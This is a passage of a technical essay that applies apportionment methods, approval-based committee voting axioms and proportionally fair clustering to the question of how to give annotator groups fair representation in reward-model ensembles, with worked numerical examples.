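Population monotonicity requires that a cluster that grows or stays the same size not lose a seat while one that shrinks or stays the same size gains one. Largest remainder fails here too. Suppose the earlier clusters of 43, 43 and 14 have one seat each, and the developer then removes unreliable annotators and recruits a few new ones, leaving clusters of 42, 17 and 15. Their exact shares are now 1.70, 0.69 and 0.61, so they get 2, 1 and 0 seats. The smallest cluster grew from 14 to 15 and lost its seat,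 while the largest shrank from 43 to 42 and gained one. Membership changes like this are common in annotation projects, since, as Coyne points out, designers have to decide whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected answers.

| Property | Largest remainder | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quota | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Upper quota | Yes | No | Nearly always |
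| House monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Population monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seats for A, B and C | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 1 |

*Phragmén’s voting methods and justified representation* confirms the two monotonicity rows. Janson shows that a party's seat count can violate quota under Sainte-Laguë only if the party has at least 1/(m − 2) of the votes, where m is the number of parties, so a violation is impossible with three clusters. For the Swedish parliament of 2010, which had eight parties, he put the chance of a violation at 0.0009 for each of the two largest.

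### The Balinski–Young impossibility

Balinski and Young proved that no method can always satisfy both quota conditions and population monotonicity. Their proof assumed, among other things, that a method treats all parties alike. Gölz and colleagues proved the result without the extra assumptions, using an example that applies equally to clusters.

Suppose ten seats represent 1,000 annotators in five clusters, one with 824 members and four with 44 each. The large cluster's exact share is 8.24 seats, so the quota rule allows it 8 or 9.

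1. If it gets 9, one small cluster has the remaining seat. Let that cluster grow to 222 members. Quota now allows it at most 2 seats, and the large cluster at most 7. At least one seat must go to another small cluster, which had none. The large cluster has lost seats and this small one has gained one, although neither changed in size.
2. If it gets 8, two small clusters have a seat each. Let the other two shrink to one member each. The large cluster's exact share rises to 9.02, so quota now gives it at least 9 seats and leaves at most one for everyone else. One of the two small clusters has to give up its seat while the large cluster gains one. Again, neither changed in size.

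With enough groups, any method that respects quota violates population monotonicity. Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, proved that four groups are enough if the number of seats can change along with the populations. Four is the minimum, because Sainte-Laguë has both properties for three groups. Whether four groups are also enough when the number of seats is fixed remains open.

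Developers with more than three clusters therefore cannot guarantee both quota and population monotonicity. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (2024) reports that, under basic conditions, only divisor methods such as D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë are population monotone. A method can, however, satisfy both quota and house monotonicity. *Approval-Based Apportionment* (Brill, Gölz and colleagues, 2019) describes one, Balinski and Young's "quota method", which works like D'Hondt but skips any party that another seat would take above its upper quota. This method would stop A from winning all five seats against four clusters of 11, but in the original example it gives 3, 2 and 0 seats, so C still gets none.

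Sainte-Laguë seems the best default for annotators. Developers often add and remove annotators, and largest remainder can fail when cluster sizes change, so it would cause trouble repeatedly. Sainte-Laguë avoids this problem, and its quota violations are rare. Largest remainder is reasonable for an ensemble that a developer builds only once.

A lottery can avoid the all-or-nothing treatment of C. In the randomised methods that Gölz and colleagues study, each group's expected number of seats equals its exact share, so C would get a seat 70% of the time. Their own method also satisfies quota and house monotonicity in every draw. A lottery suits jury learning, where the system draws many juries for each item, better than an ensemble that the developer draws once and keeps. For labelling, the developer can instead divide the places for many items at once. Ten items with five labels each provide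 50 places, which divide exactly into 28, 15 and 7, with the 7 going to C. Dividing them one item at a time by the same fixed rule would give C either none or ten.

### Who gains from merging or splitting?

Balinski and Young showed that, under any of the three methods, merging two parties changes their combined total by at most one seat. Under D'Hondt, parties that merge never lose seats, and by Janson's formula B and C would gain 0.28 seats on average. Under Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder, the average gain is zero, though a particular merger can gain or lose a seat.

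Several mergers together can make a large difference. Under D'Hondt, the four clusters of 11 win no seats separately but would win two as a single cluster of 44. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) finds a similar effect in Poland's 2023 election, where three opposition parties ran separately and won 157, 65 and 26 seats. Each would have gained seats if they had run together.

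Adams's method, which rounds every share up, creates the opposite incentive. *Sequential Apportionment from Stationary Divisor Methods* (2025) shows that it is the same as giving every party one seat and dividing the rest by D'Hondt. With six seats, A, B and C would get 3, 2 and 1. If the clustering algorithm split A into four clusters of 14, each of the four would get a seat, and B would drop to one.

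Balinski and Young considered D'Hondt particularly suitable for parliaments because it encourages coalitions. That reason does not apply to clusters, which cannot negotiate a joint programme as merging parties can. Clusters merge because a developer set the algorithm to produce fewer of them. Under Sainte-Laguë, B and C have two seats between them whether or not they merge. After merging, both seats go to reward models that rank y first, so C's support for z is no longer represented.

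### Thresholds and minimum cluster sizes

Many countries that use proportional representation exclude parties below a minimum share of the vote. Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, trace Germany's 5% threshold, introduced in 1953, to the experience of the Weimar Republic, where parliament had up to 15 parties and governments kept falling. Thresholds also waste votes. In Turkey's 2002 election, a 10% threshold excluded parties with 46% of the vote, and a party with 34% won nearly two thirds of the seats.

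For annotators, the counterpart of an electoral threshold is a minimum cluster size. It is useful because a reward model fitted to too few comparisons can serve its cluster badly, as in the film-review experiments. The minimum should therefore be a number of comparisons rather than a percentage of annotators, since 2% of a large dataset may be plenty of data and 20% of a small one may not. Political stability is not a reason for a minimum here, because reward models do not have to form a government.

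A developer also has to decide what happens to people in clusters below the minimum. Dropping C's members leaves 56 people in A and 30 in B, so A would get seven of ten seats and B three. If C's members instead join B, whose ranking is closer to theirs, A gets six seats and B four.

Delemazure and colleagues study several ways to reassign votes like this, using voters' rankings of the parties. "Direct winners only" keeps the parties that reach the threshold on first choices and moves all other voters to their favourite among those. "Single transferable vote" removes the smallest party, moves its voters to their next choice, and repeats until every remaining party reaches the threshold. The difference matters when a minority is fragmented. With a minimum of 12, the first rule would move all four clusters of 11 into A. The second would remove one of them first, and if its members preferred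 another small cluster to A, that cluster would grow to 22 and survive. In surveys of 4,046 people about the 2024 European election in France, these rules greatly reduced wasted votes without fragmenting the parliament.

A limited number of seats itself creates a threshold. According to *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (2018), a party is sure of a seat under D'Hondt or Sainte-Laguë only if it has more than 1/(S + 1) of the votes, where S is the number of seats. With five seats that is 16.7%, so C's seat under Sainte-Laguë depends on how the other annotators divide. With seven seats it is 12.5%, and C is sure of a seat under both methods. In an example in *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026), a party with 8.9% of the votes clears the legal threshold but wins none of six seats under D'Hondt, though it would win one under largest remainder.

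Some countries have deliberately raised this hidden threshold. Sweden adopted a modified Sainte-Laguë method in 1952. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) explains that the change makes a small party's first seat harder to win but does not affect how seats are divided among parties that already have one. The usual version replaces the first divisor, 1, with 1.4. In the example, this lowers C's first figure from 14 to 10, which ties with B's figure for a second seat, so the fifth seat would have to be decided by lot.

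### Extra seats for small clusters

Degressive proportionality instead gives small groups more seats per head than large ones. The European Parliament's 2007 definition requires that each member from a larger country represent more citizens than each member from a smaller one, and that no smaller country have more seats than a larger one.

In 2011 a group of mathematicians and a political scientist proposed the Cambridge Compromise, a formula for dividing seats in the European Parliament among member countries. *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, 2011) describes the calculation. Each country gets five seats, plus one for every 819,000 citizens or part of that number, up to a total of 96. Malta would have had one seat for every 69,000 people and Germany one for every 852,000.

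The formula gives the same result as giving each country six seats and allocating the rest by D'Hondt. With one seat per cluster instead of six, this becomes Adams's method, which gives A two of the five seats, B two and C one. A then has 28 annotators per seat, B has 15 and C has 14. A no longer has a majority, so C now has real influence. If the developer averages the ensemble's rewards, the winner changes from x to y.

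The case for such a rule in Europe is partly constitutional. Grimmett notes that the Union consists of both states, which are equal in international law, and citizens, who are equal as voters. The base seats reflect the equality of states, and the proportional seats reflect the equality of citizens. A national or linguistic community might claim a similar status among annotators, but a cluster that an algorithm found in people's choices has no such claim. Square-root weights also give larger groups less weight per member, but the argument for them fails when members of a cluster tend to agree.

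A stronger reason to give some groups extra seats is that they have more at stake. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The researchers argue for such juries on the grounds that some groups are more often the targets of abuse. This argument justifies extra seats for particular groups on particular questions, whatever their size, but not for a small cluster that merely likes long answers.

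The main objection to degressive seats is that they treat people unequally. In the example, each member of C has twice the representation of a member of A, and A's united majority can lose. The bonus also has no natural limit, since many formulas satisfy the definition.

Seats must also be whole numbers, so in some cases no allocation satisfies the definition exactly. The Cambridge group therefore proposed applying the condition on citizens per seat only before rounding, which *Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament* (2011) criticises as weakening the principle. The group's own allocation gave France fewer citizens per seat than the less populous United Kingdom. The Parliament shelved the plan. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) says a major political obstacle was that middle-sized countries would have lost seats.

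### Annotators do not choose their clusters

Voters choose a party and can leave it at the next election, whereas developers assign annotators to clusters, and the annotators may never find out where they were placed. Delemazure and colleagues found that between 5% and 29% of the voters in their surveys planned to vote for a larger party than the one they ranked first. An annotator in a cluster just below the minimum size cannot switch to a larger one to make their vote count.

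Apportionment also takes the parties and their votes as given, but a developer's choices affect the sizes of clusters. If the developer asks for two clusters instead of three, the sizes change from 56, 30 and 14 to 56 and 44, and any of the methods above would divide the five seats 3 to 2. Seats are divided proportionally under either clustering, but C is a separate cluster only when the developer asks for three.

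The monotonicity guarantees have the same limitation. They apply only when the parties stay the same, but a developer who adds annotators or reward models will often rerun the clustering. C's members may then be spread across new clusters, and no apportionment theorem rules that out.

Delemazure and colleagues note another difference between elections and clustering. When a university sorts students into optional courses, each student cares only about the course they attend, whereas voters care about the whole parliament. Annotators resemble the students if each user gets a model trained for their cluster, and the voters if everyone shares one model. With a shared model, a reward model that fits a group of annotators well is of little use to them if the other reward models outvote it.

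Even with fixed clusters, seats measure representation accurately only when each group's interests are separate. Aziz (2018), in *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond*, explains that proportionality is easy to define when voters fall into disjoint groups, everyone in a group supports the same candidates, and no candidate has support from two groups. A, B and C do not meet these conditions, because B's favourite response, y, is worth 0.9 to B but also 0.6 to A. A reward model that favours y therefore partly represents A too, but apportionment counts that seat only for B.

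## What is a group owed when groups overlap?

Clustering puts each annotator in a single group, but someone may agree with one set of people about religion and with another about how long an answer should be. Any partition preserves one of these groupings and loses the other. In the three-cluster example, B and C both rank response x last, yet apportionment treats them as if they had nothing in common.

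Approval-based committee voting doesn't require clusters. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and a voting rule selects a committee of fixed size. For reward models, the voters are annotators, the candidates are reward functions that a developer proposes, and each annotator approves every function they could accept. A group is any set of annotators who approve some of the same functions, so one annotator can belong to many groups.

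Suppose the annotators in the example approve the following candidates:

| Reward functions | Who approves them | Supporters of each |
|---|---|---|
| a1 to a5 | A | 56 |
| b1 to b3 | B | 30 |
| c1 | C | 14 |
| s1, s2 | B and C | 44 |

With 100 annotators and five seats, the Hare quota is 20 people per seat. C's 14 members are too few to claim a seat alone. B and C together have 44 members, enough for two seats, and they agree on two functions that could fill them. If they agreed on none, they would have no joint claim.

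### Four standards of representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into axioms in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. Let n be the number of people and k the number of seats.

- Justified representation (JR): in every group of at least n/k people who all approve some candidate, at least one person approves a member of the committee.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): for every whole number ℓ, if at least ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ candidates, the committee includes at least ℓ candidates that someone in the group approves.
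- Extended justified representation (EJR): in every such group, at least one person approves ℓ or more members of the committee.
- The core: no group of people can name a set of t candidates, where the group has at least t × n/k members, such that each of them approves more candidates in that set than on the committee.

EJR implies PJR, which implies JR, and the core implies all three. *Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) added PJR to the original list.

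The committee a1 to a5 violates JR. A simple count would select it because its five functions have the most approvals, but 44 people approve none of them. Replacing a5 with s1 satisfies JR because everyone then approves at least one function on the committee. The new committee still violates PJR because B and C can together claim two seats but have only one.

The committee a1, a2, a3, b1, c1 satisfies PJR but violates EJR. B's members approve b1 and C's approve c1, so the group of 44 has two functions in total, but no member approves both. Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder gave the same division of seats. It was proportional when B and C counted as separate parties, but it fails EJR once their agreement on s1 and s2 counts.

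Aziz and colleagues give an example that satisfies EJR but is outside the core. Twenty people fill ten seats, so the quota is two people per seat. Six of them approve x1. Three of the six also approve y, and the other three approve z. The remaining 14 people approve x2 to x10. If the committee is x1 to x10, each of the six has one approved candidate. Six people are enough for three seats, and x1, y and z would give each of them two approved candidates. EJR doesn't entitle them to this, because x1 is the only candidate all six approve.

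### Hare and Droop quotas

These definitions use the Hare quota, so with a single seat, JR constrains the choice only if every voter approves the same candidate. *Justified Representation* (Casey and Elkind, 2025) studies versions based on the Droop quota, in which a group can claim ℓ seats if it has more than ℓ × n/(k+1) members. In the example, a group needs more than 16.7 people per seat instead of 20.

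The Droop quota raises A's claim from two seats to three. B and C together still have a claim to two, and C alone has none. The committee a1, a2, b1, b2, c1 is in the core under the Hare quota, even though A is a majority and holds only two of the five seats. Under the Droop quota, A has a valid objection to this committee. C would have a claim to a seat of its own if the committee had eight seats under Hare or seven under Droop.

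### One satisfied member is enough

| Committee | JR | PJR | EJR | Core (Hare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | No | No | No | No |
| a1, a2, a3, a4, s1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| a1, a2, a3, b1, c1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a1, a2, a3, s1, s2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth committee gives C nothing, yet it meets every standard. EJR requires only that one of the 44 people in B and C have two approved functions, and all 30 members of B do. The core does not help C either, because an objection has to make every participant better off, and the two seats that B and C can claim would leave B's members no better off. But EJR rules out the third committee, in which C has a function of its own.

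A stricter rule would require every member of a large, agreeing group to approve of at least one winning candidate. Aziz and colleagues show that this can be impossible. In their example, nine people fill three seats, and each of four candidates has exactly three supporters, at least one of whom approves nobody else. Representing every supporter would therefore require seating all four candidates.

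JR does limit how many people can be left with nothing they approved on the committee. At most 19 supporters of any one function can be in that position, because 20 would violate JR. But C has fewer than 19 members. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out another weakness. If a platform selects seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy JR, and the other five places can then go to any opinions.

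Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues compared the axioms by how many elected candidates a group's members approve on average. When k divides n, EJR guarantees a group with a claim to ℓ seats an average of at least (ℓ − 1)/2. For B and C, that is only half a function. PJR offers no better guarantee than JR, and both can leave the average at 1 or below however large the group is. In the worst case, n people fill n seats, and each person approves the same n candidates plus one personal favourite. A committee of the personal favourites satisfies PJR, although everyone could have had n approved candidates instead of one.

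Their argument for PJR is that EJR can rule out a perfectly even division. In their example, eight voters fill four seats, and only one committee lets each member represent two voters who approve of that member. Four of the voters also all approve of two other candidates, so EJR requires at least one of those four to approve of two committee members, but no voter does on that committee. They suggest that even division matters most in a parliament, while EJR suits cases such as a seminar series funded by several research groups, where a large group that gets too little might withdraw its money.

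### Three voting rules

Proportional approval voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives every possible committee a score. A person who approves of j members adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to the score, so each additional approved member adds less. In the example, the committee a1, a2, a3, s1, s2 has the highest score, 168.7. Replacing s1 and s2 with b1 and b2 lowers the score to 147.7.

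PAV satisfies EJR because it picks the committee with the highest score, and any committee that violates EJR could get a higher score by swapping one member. Suppose 40 of 100 people all approved an unelected function and each had at most one approved member. Adding the function would raise the score by at least 40 × 1/2, or 20. The losses from removing each of the resulting six members in turn would add up to at most 1 per person, or 100 in total, so removing the least valuable one would lower the score by at most 16.7. The swap would therefore raise the score. Aziz and colleagues proved that among rules of this type, only the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on guarantee EJR.

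The Method of Equal Shares gives each person a budget of 1 and charges one quota for each candidate. The supporters split the cost equally, except that anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left. The rule repeatedly buys the candidate with the lowest price per supporter. In the example, A's members buy two functions at 0.36 each and have 16 left between them, too little for a third. B and C then buy s1 and s2 at 0.45 each. One seat remains empty, as is common with this rule. Casey and Elkind show that raising each budget slightly extends the guarantee to the Droop quota without overfilling the committee. In the example, raising it to about 1.2 lets A buy a third function.

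Sequential Phragmén, which Lars Edvard Phragmén devised in the 1890s, has people earn money at a constant rate instead. As soon as a candidate's supporters have enough money between them, they buy it and their balances return to zero. If each person earns 1 per unit of time and a function costs 20, A buys its first function at time 0.36, B and C buy s1 at 0.45, and further purchases follow at 0.71, 0.91 and 1.07.

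All three rules select three functions for A plus s1 and s2, so C's members get two functions they approve, although C could claim none on its own. If B and C approved no functions in common, PAV and Phragmén would give A three seats, B two and C none, as D'Hondt does.

| Rule | Guarantee to groups that agree | Always in the core? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | EJR, Hare and Droop | No | Slow in the worst case |
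| Equal Shares | EJR under Hare, and under Droop with larger budgets | No | Fast |
| Sequential Phragmén | PJR, Hare and Droop | No | Fast |

Finding the committee with the highest PAV score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A local search that starts from any committee and keeps making worthwhile swaps is fast and still guarantees EJR. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues showed that filling seats one at a time with whichever candidate raises the score most can violate even JR when there are six or more seats.

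### The core is never empty

Aziz and colleagues left open whether every election has a committee in the core. In *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that every election has one. They had set out to find an approximate result, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long interactive session with them.

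The proof attaches a payment plan to a committee. Each person has a budget of 1, pays some of it to committee members they approve, and keeps the rest as a reserve. The plan has to meet four conditions:

1. Each person's payments and reserve add up to 1.
2. Nobody pays any one member more than they keep in reserve.
3. The supporters of each unelected candidate hold less than one quota in reserve between them.
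4. No member receives more than one quota in total.

For a1, a2, a3, s1, s2, an even split works. Members of A give 1/4 to each of their three functions and keep 1/4, while members of B and C give 1/3 to each of s1 and s2 and keep 1/3. Each elected function receives less than 15, and the supporters of any unelected function keep at most 14 in total, so every total is below the quota of 20.

Any committee with such a plan is in the core. Suppose everyone in a group prefers another set of candidates to the committee, and we charge each person their old payment for every committee member who stays and their full reserve for every new candidate they approve. Each person gains more approved candidates than they lose, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each person is charged at least 1 and the total charge is at least the number of people in the group. But by conditions 3 and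 4, each candidate in the set collects at most one quota, and the new ones collect less, so the group has fewer people than the set requires.

PAV always satisfies the first three conditions if people split their budgets evenly, but it can violate the fourth. Becker and colleagues give an example with four people and eight seats, so a seat costs half a person. Two people approve the same two candidates, and each also approves one of their own. The other two people approve six different candidates. PAV can select the two shared candidates and those six. The first two people each pay 1/3 to each shared candidate, so each shared candidate receives 2/3, more than the permitted 1/2. As half the electorate, these two people could claim four seats, which would give each of them three approved candidates instead of two.

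The new rule, called the harmonic entropy rule, therefore allows uneven payments but favours plans that are as even as possible. It scores every plan that meets conditions 1, 2 and 4, and selects the committee with the highest-scoring plan. A budget split into d equal parts scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), the same as in PAV.

To score an uneven budget, the rule repeatedly cuts the largest parts to a common size and combines what it removes into one new part of that size. Each step raises the score by the size of the largest part before the cut. Once all the parts are equal, the score is known, and subtracting the total gain from it gives the score of the original budget. A budget of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 becomes six equal parts after three steps and scores about 1.30, compared with 1.5 for equal thirds.

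This definition lets the argument for PAV work again. If the supporters of an unelected candidate held a full quota in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the score by at least one quota, which is 20 in the example. Removing some member of the enlarged committee would lower the score by at most n/(k+1), or 16.7. The swap would raise the score overall, so the highest-scoring committee must also satisfy condition 3.

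Finding the highest-scoring committee is NP-hard, but the proof needs only a committee that no single swap improves by much. Local search finds one in polynomial time, and in the example it would need at most 137 swaps. The proof assistant Lean has checked the existence theorem for the Hare quota. Becker and colleagues also prove that a committee in the Droop core always exists and can be found in polynomial time.

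The rule guarantees core+, a property stronger than the core that also rules out objections in which people take part with only a fraction of their weight. This protects C from the committee a1, a2, a3, b1, b2. C's members approve none of these candidates, so they keep their whole budgets, 14 in total. B's members have to keep at least 1/3 each, which adds at least 10. The supporters of s1 therefore hold at least 24 in reserve, more than a quota, so no valid payment plan exists. This committee satisfies the core but not core+. C is protected only because B also supports s1, since c1's supporters hold just 14 in reserve and could not object by themselves.

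Core+ is also easier to check than the core. Testing whether a committee is in the core can be extremely slow, but a standard linear programme can quickly determine whether a valid payment plan exists. Someone outside the company could run this test with only the list of approvals and the chosen committee.

### When a reward function can hold several seats

A developer can count a reward function twice by doubling its weight in the ensemble, just as a party can win many seats, while a single politician can hold only one. *Approval-Based Apportionment: Like Portioning, Approximately like Committee Voting* (Gölz and Yaghoubizade, 2026) shows that several axioms become identical when parties can win multiple seats.

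One of them is full justified representation (FJR), a standard between EJR and the core. If a group is large enough to claim t seats and can name t candidates of whom each member approves at least β, FJR requires at least one member to have β approved candidates on the committee. No candidate needs the approval of every member of the group. In the 20-person example, the six people with x1, y and z have such a claim under FJR, with t = 3 and β = 2, but not under EJR.

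An averaging argument shows that EJR implies FJR once candidates can repeat. The six people give at least 12 approvals to three candidates, so some candidate has at least four supporters. Here it is x1, which all six approve. Four people make up two quotas, and x1 can now hold two seats, so its supporters have an ordinary EJR claim to both. The same calculation works for any group and any numbers. Gölz and Yaghoubizade prove by a similar argument that PJR becomes equivalent to its stronger variants in this setting.

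PAV also improves when candidates can repeat. Brill and colleagues had already proved that its committees are then always in the core, and Becker and colleagues show that the harmonic entropy rule selects the same committees. Developers who are willing to weight reward functions can therefore use PAV, the older and simpler rule. Annotators also need to agree on less, because B and C could claim two seats with only s1 in common.

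### When each person judges only a few items

So far we have assumed that every annotator gives an opinion on every candidate. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) studied what can be guaranteed when voters judge only some of the candidates, using Polis as their model. In the Polis consultation on ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 11 of them.

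A platform can't guarantee JR from each comment's approval rate alone. Suppose half the participants approve only comment 1 and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. With two places to fill, JR requires comment 1. But all three comments have 50% approval, so the platform can't tell them apart unless the same person votes on at least two of them. If it decides in advance who will see which comments, most participants will never see a pair that reveals the difference. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some committee sizes, the number of participants needed for JR grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments.

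Choosing comments in light of earlier votes is far more efficient. Their algorithm keeps a provisional committee of comments and asks each new participant to vote on all of its members plus a few other comments. It uses the votes to estimate how much each comment would add to the PAV score, then makes a swap when one looks worthwhile. This achieves EJR with high probability. The number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but it grows with roughly the sixth power of committee size, or the third power if an approximate version of EJR is acceptable.

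The researchers simulated a more efficient version on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants, each voting on 20 comments, and selected five, seven or ten comments. This version met a sufficient condition for EJR in 83% of runs and came within 25% of it in the rest. Selecting the most approved comments missed the condition in 38% of runs, even with access to everyone's votes. The researchers estimated missing votes statistically, so the results depend partly on those estimates.

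Some platforms routinely fill in missing votes. Hafid and colleagues describe how Remesh, a commercial consultation tool, predicts them from the text of the opinions and the votes of other participants. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual group agrees with everyone else, the committee can satisfy JR or EJR for the predicted votes and still leave that group out.

### From approvals to reward models

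Preference datasets contain choices between responses rather than approvals of reward functions, and few annotators could evaluate a function directly. A developer could instead count an annotator as approving any function that correctly predicts a large enough share of their choices. The result depends heavily on how large that share must be.

Suppose the candidates are the six possible rankings of x, y and z, and each can hold several seats. If annotators approve only rankings that match all three of their pairwise choices, each cluster approves only its own ranking. PAV then gives A three seats, B two and C none. If two matches out of three are enough, B and C approve each other's rankings, and A and B both approve the ranking y, x, z.

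With this lower threshold, PAV gives four of the five seats to y, x, z and the last to a ranking that both B and C accept. C gains a seat, but y, x, z is the same compromise that the pooled reward model produced, and it is nobody's own ranking. None of the five functions ranks A's favourite, x, first, although A is a majority. The committee is still in the core because approvals don't record whether an annotator likes a function or merely tolerates it.

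Approvals inferred from few choices are also unreliable. Suppose the threshold is 70% and each annotator has made 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM. An annotator who would agree with a function 60% of the time in the long run has a 16% chance of appearing to approve it, and one who would agree 80% of the time has a 16% chance of appearing not to. A group just above the quota could easily lose its claim through such errors.

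Reward functions do have an advantage over comments on Polis, because every choice an annotator makes between two responses is evidence about all the candidate functions, each of which predicts one answer or the other, whereas a vote on one comment may reveal nothing about another. Developers can learn more from each choice by showing annotators pairs on which the candidate functions disagree. They also need to test each function on choices they did not use to fit it, or annotators will appear to approve of functions that only memorised their answers.

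JR, EJR and the core protect a group only if the list of candidates includes something its members can approve, so a developer who offers five variations on the pooled model could satisfy all three without changing anything. Fitting functions only to the clusters would bring back the problem of hidden alliances, since s1 and s2 might never appear. A better list would include functions fitted to many overlapping sets of annotators, such as people who share a trait, people who agree on one topic, and random samples. Small groups would still be at a disadvantage, since they supply few comparisons.

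Even a well-chosen committee guarantees people seats but not influence. In the committee a1, a2, a3, s1, s2, every member of C approves two functions, but A's three functions still win any vote on which they agree, as they do when seats are apportioned.

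## Can the clustering itself be made proportional?

With approvals, each annotator must say yes or no to every reward function, and the chosen committee can change with the threshold for a yes. Distances avoid the threshold by treating each annotator, and each reward function the developer could use, as a point. The distance between two points measures disagreement, for instance the share of response pairs that they would order differently. The developer picks k reward functions as cluster centres, and each annotator joins the nearest one. In the three-cluster example, if distance is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, B and C are 1 apart, A and B are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart.

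### Why k-means can neglect a large group

k-means picks the centres that minimise the total squared distance from people to their nearest centre, and k-median does the same with plain distance. Under either objective, a few people who lie far apart can add more to the total than a crowd who lie close together.

Suppose 100 annotators lie on a line and the developer wants five centres, one for every 20 people. Eighty annotators hold similar views, with 20 each at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other 20 are scattered, with five each at 100, 120, 140 and 160. The table shows the lowest possible total for each way of dividing the centres between the two groups.

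| Centres for the 80 | Centres for the 20 | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 140 | 1,020 |
| 3 | 2 | 220 | 2,010 |
| 4 | 1 | 400 | 10,000 |

Both methods choose the first row, although the last row is the proportional one. Four distinct views, each held by 20 people, share one reward function, while each scattered set of five gets its own.

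*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) uses public parks to illustrate the problem. Two dense urban districts and one sprawling suburb each have the same population, and the city can build three parks. Minimising residents' total distance to their nearest park can put two parks in the suburb and leave the two districts to share the third.

K-means favours people whose views are far from each other's, and they may well be a minority, so it isn't biased against minorities as such. It disadvantages groups of any size whose differences are small compared with the spread of everyone else.

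### Proportional fairness

Chen and colleagues call a set of k centres proportionally fair if no group of at least n/k people would all be strictly closer to the same unused centre than to their nearest chosen one. This is the core, adapted to people who care only about their nearest centre. Larger groups with a claim to several centres need no separate rule, because if all the members of such a group could gain from that many new centres, at least n/k of them would gain from the same one.

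On the line, the 20 people at each of positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 can object unless a centre is exactly where they are, so four centres go to these 80 people and one to the scattered 20. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, whereas much other work on fair clustering starts from named groups. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) describes the most prominent goal of fair clustering as giving every cluster the same demographic mix as the whole population. That would defeat the purpose of clustering annotators wherever demographics correlate with preferences, because each cluster would reproduce the disagreements of the full pool.

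Groups smaller than n/k have no claim to a centre. If the developer wants only two centres in the three-cluster example, a group needs 50 people. A is entitled to a centre, but the 44 people in B and C are not, even together. k-median would have given B the second centre. Adding a third centre, or using the Droop quota with two, would lower the requirement to 33.3 people and give B and C a joint claim. Chen and colleagues list robustness to outliers among the advantages of their definition, but a minority of 14% can also count as an outlier.

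Sometimes no set of centres is proportionally fair. Chen and colleagues prove this with six people in two distant groups of three, and three centres to place. One group must make do with a single centre. Its members' distances to the three possible locations form a cycle:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Third person | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the centre is at p, the first and second person would each halve their distance by switching to r, and two people are enough to object. Locations q and r fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore define an approximate version, in which a set of centres is ρ-proportional if no group of n/k people could all get more than ρ times closer to a centre by switching to an unused location. In this example, the best possible ρ is 2.

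### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Capture, works as follows:

1. Start with a circle of radius zero around every possible centre, and enlarge all the circles at the same rate.
2. When the circle around an unopened centre contains at least n/k people who are still free, open that centre and assign them to it.
3. Keep enlarging the circles of open centres, and assign any free person they reach.
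4. Stop when nobody is free.

On the line, centres open immediately at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If centres can only be where annotators are, the fifth opens when the radius reaches 40, because a circle of that size around 120 or 140 covers all the scattered people.

The result is always (1 + √2)-proportional, where 1 + √2 is about 2.41. Suppose a group of n/k people would all prefer an unused centre c, and let R be the distance from c to the group's farthest member. If everyone in the group had still been free at radius R, the algorithm would have opened c. So some member, at distance s from c, already had a centre within R. Switching to c brings that person at most R/s times closer. The farthest member can reach the same centre by way of c and that person, a distance of at most 2R + s, so switching brings the farthest member at most 2 + s/R times closer. As R/s grows, the first limit rises and the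 second falls. They are equal at 1 + √2, so at least one of these two people gains no more than that factor.

The best possible factor is still unknown in general. For seven years it was known only to lie between 2 and 2.41, until *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) raised the lower bound to 2.1508 with a case found by computer search. That case depends on some people's positions being unavailable as centres. When every position is available, the best factor is exactly 2. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) gives the proof, which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol generated. The result holds even under the Droop quota, and all the centres can be positions that people occupy. It is therefore always possible to choose k annotators' reward functions that represent everyone with a factor of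 2.

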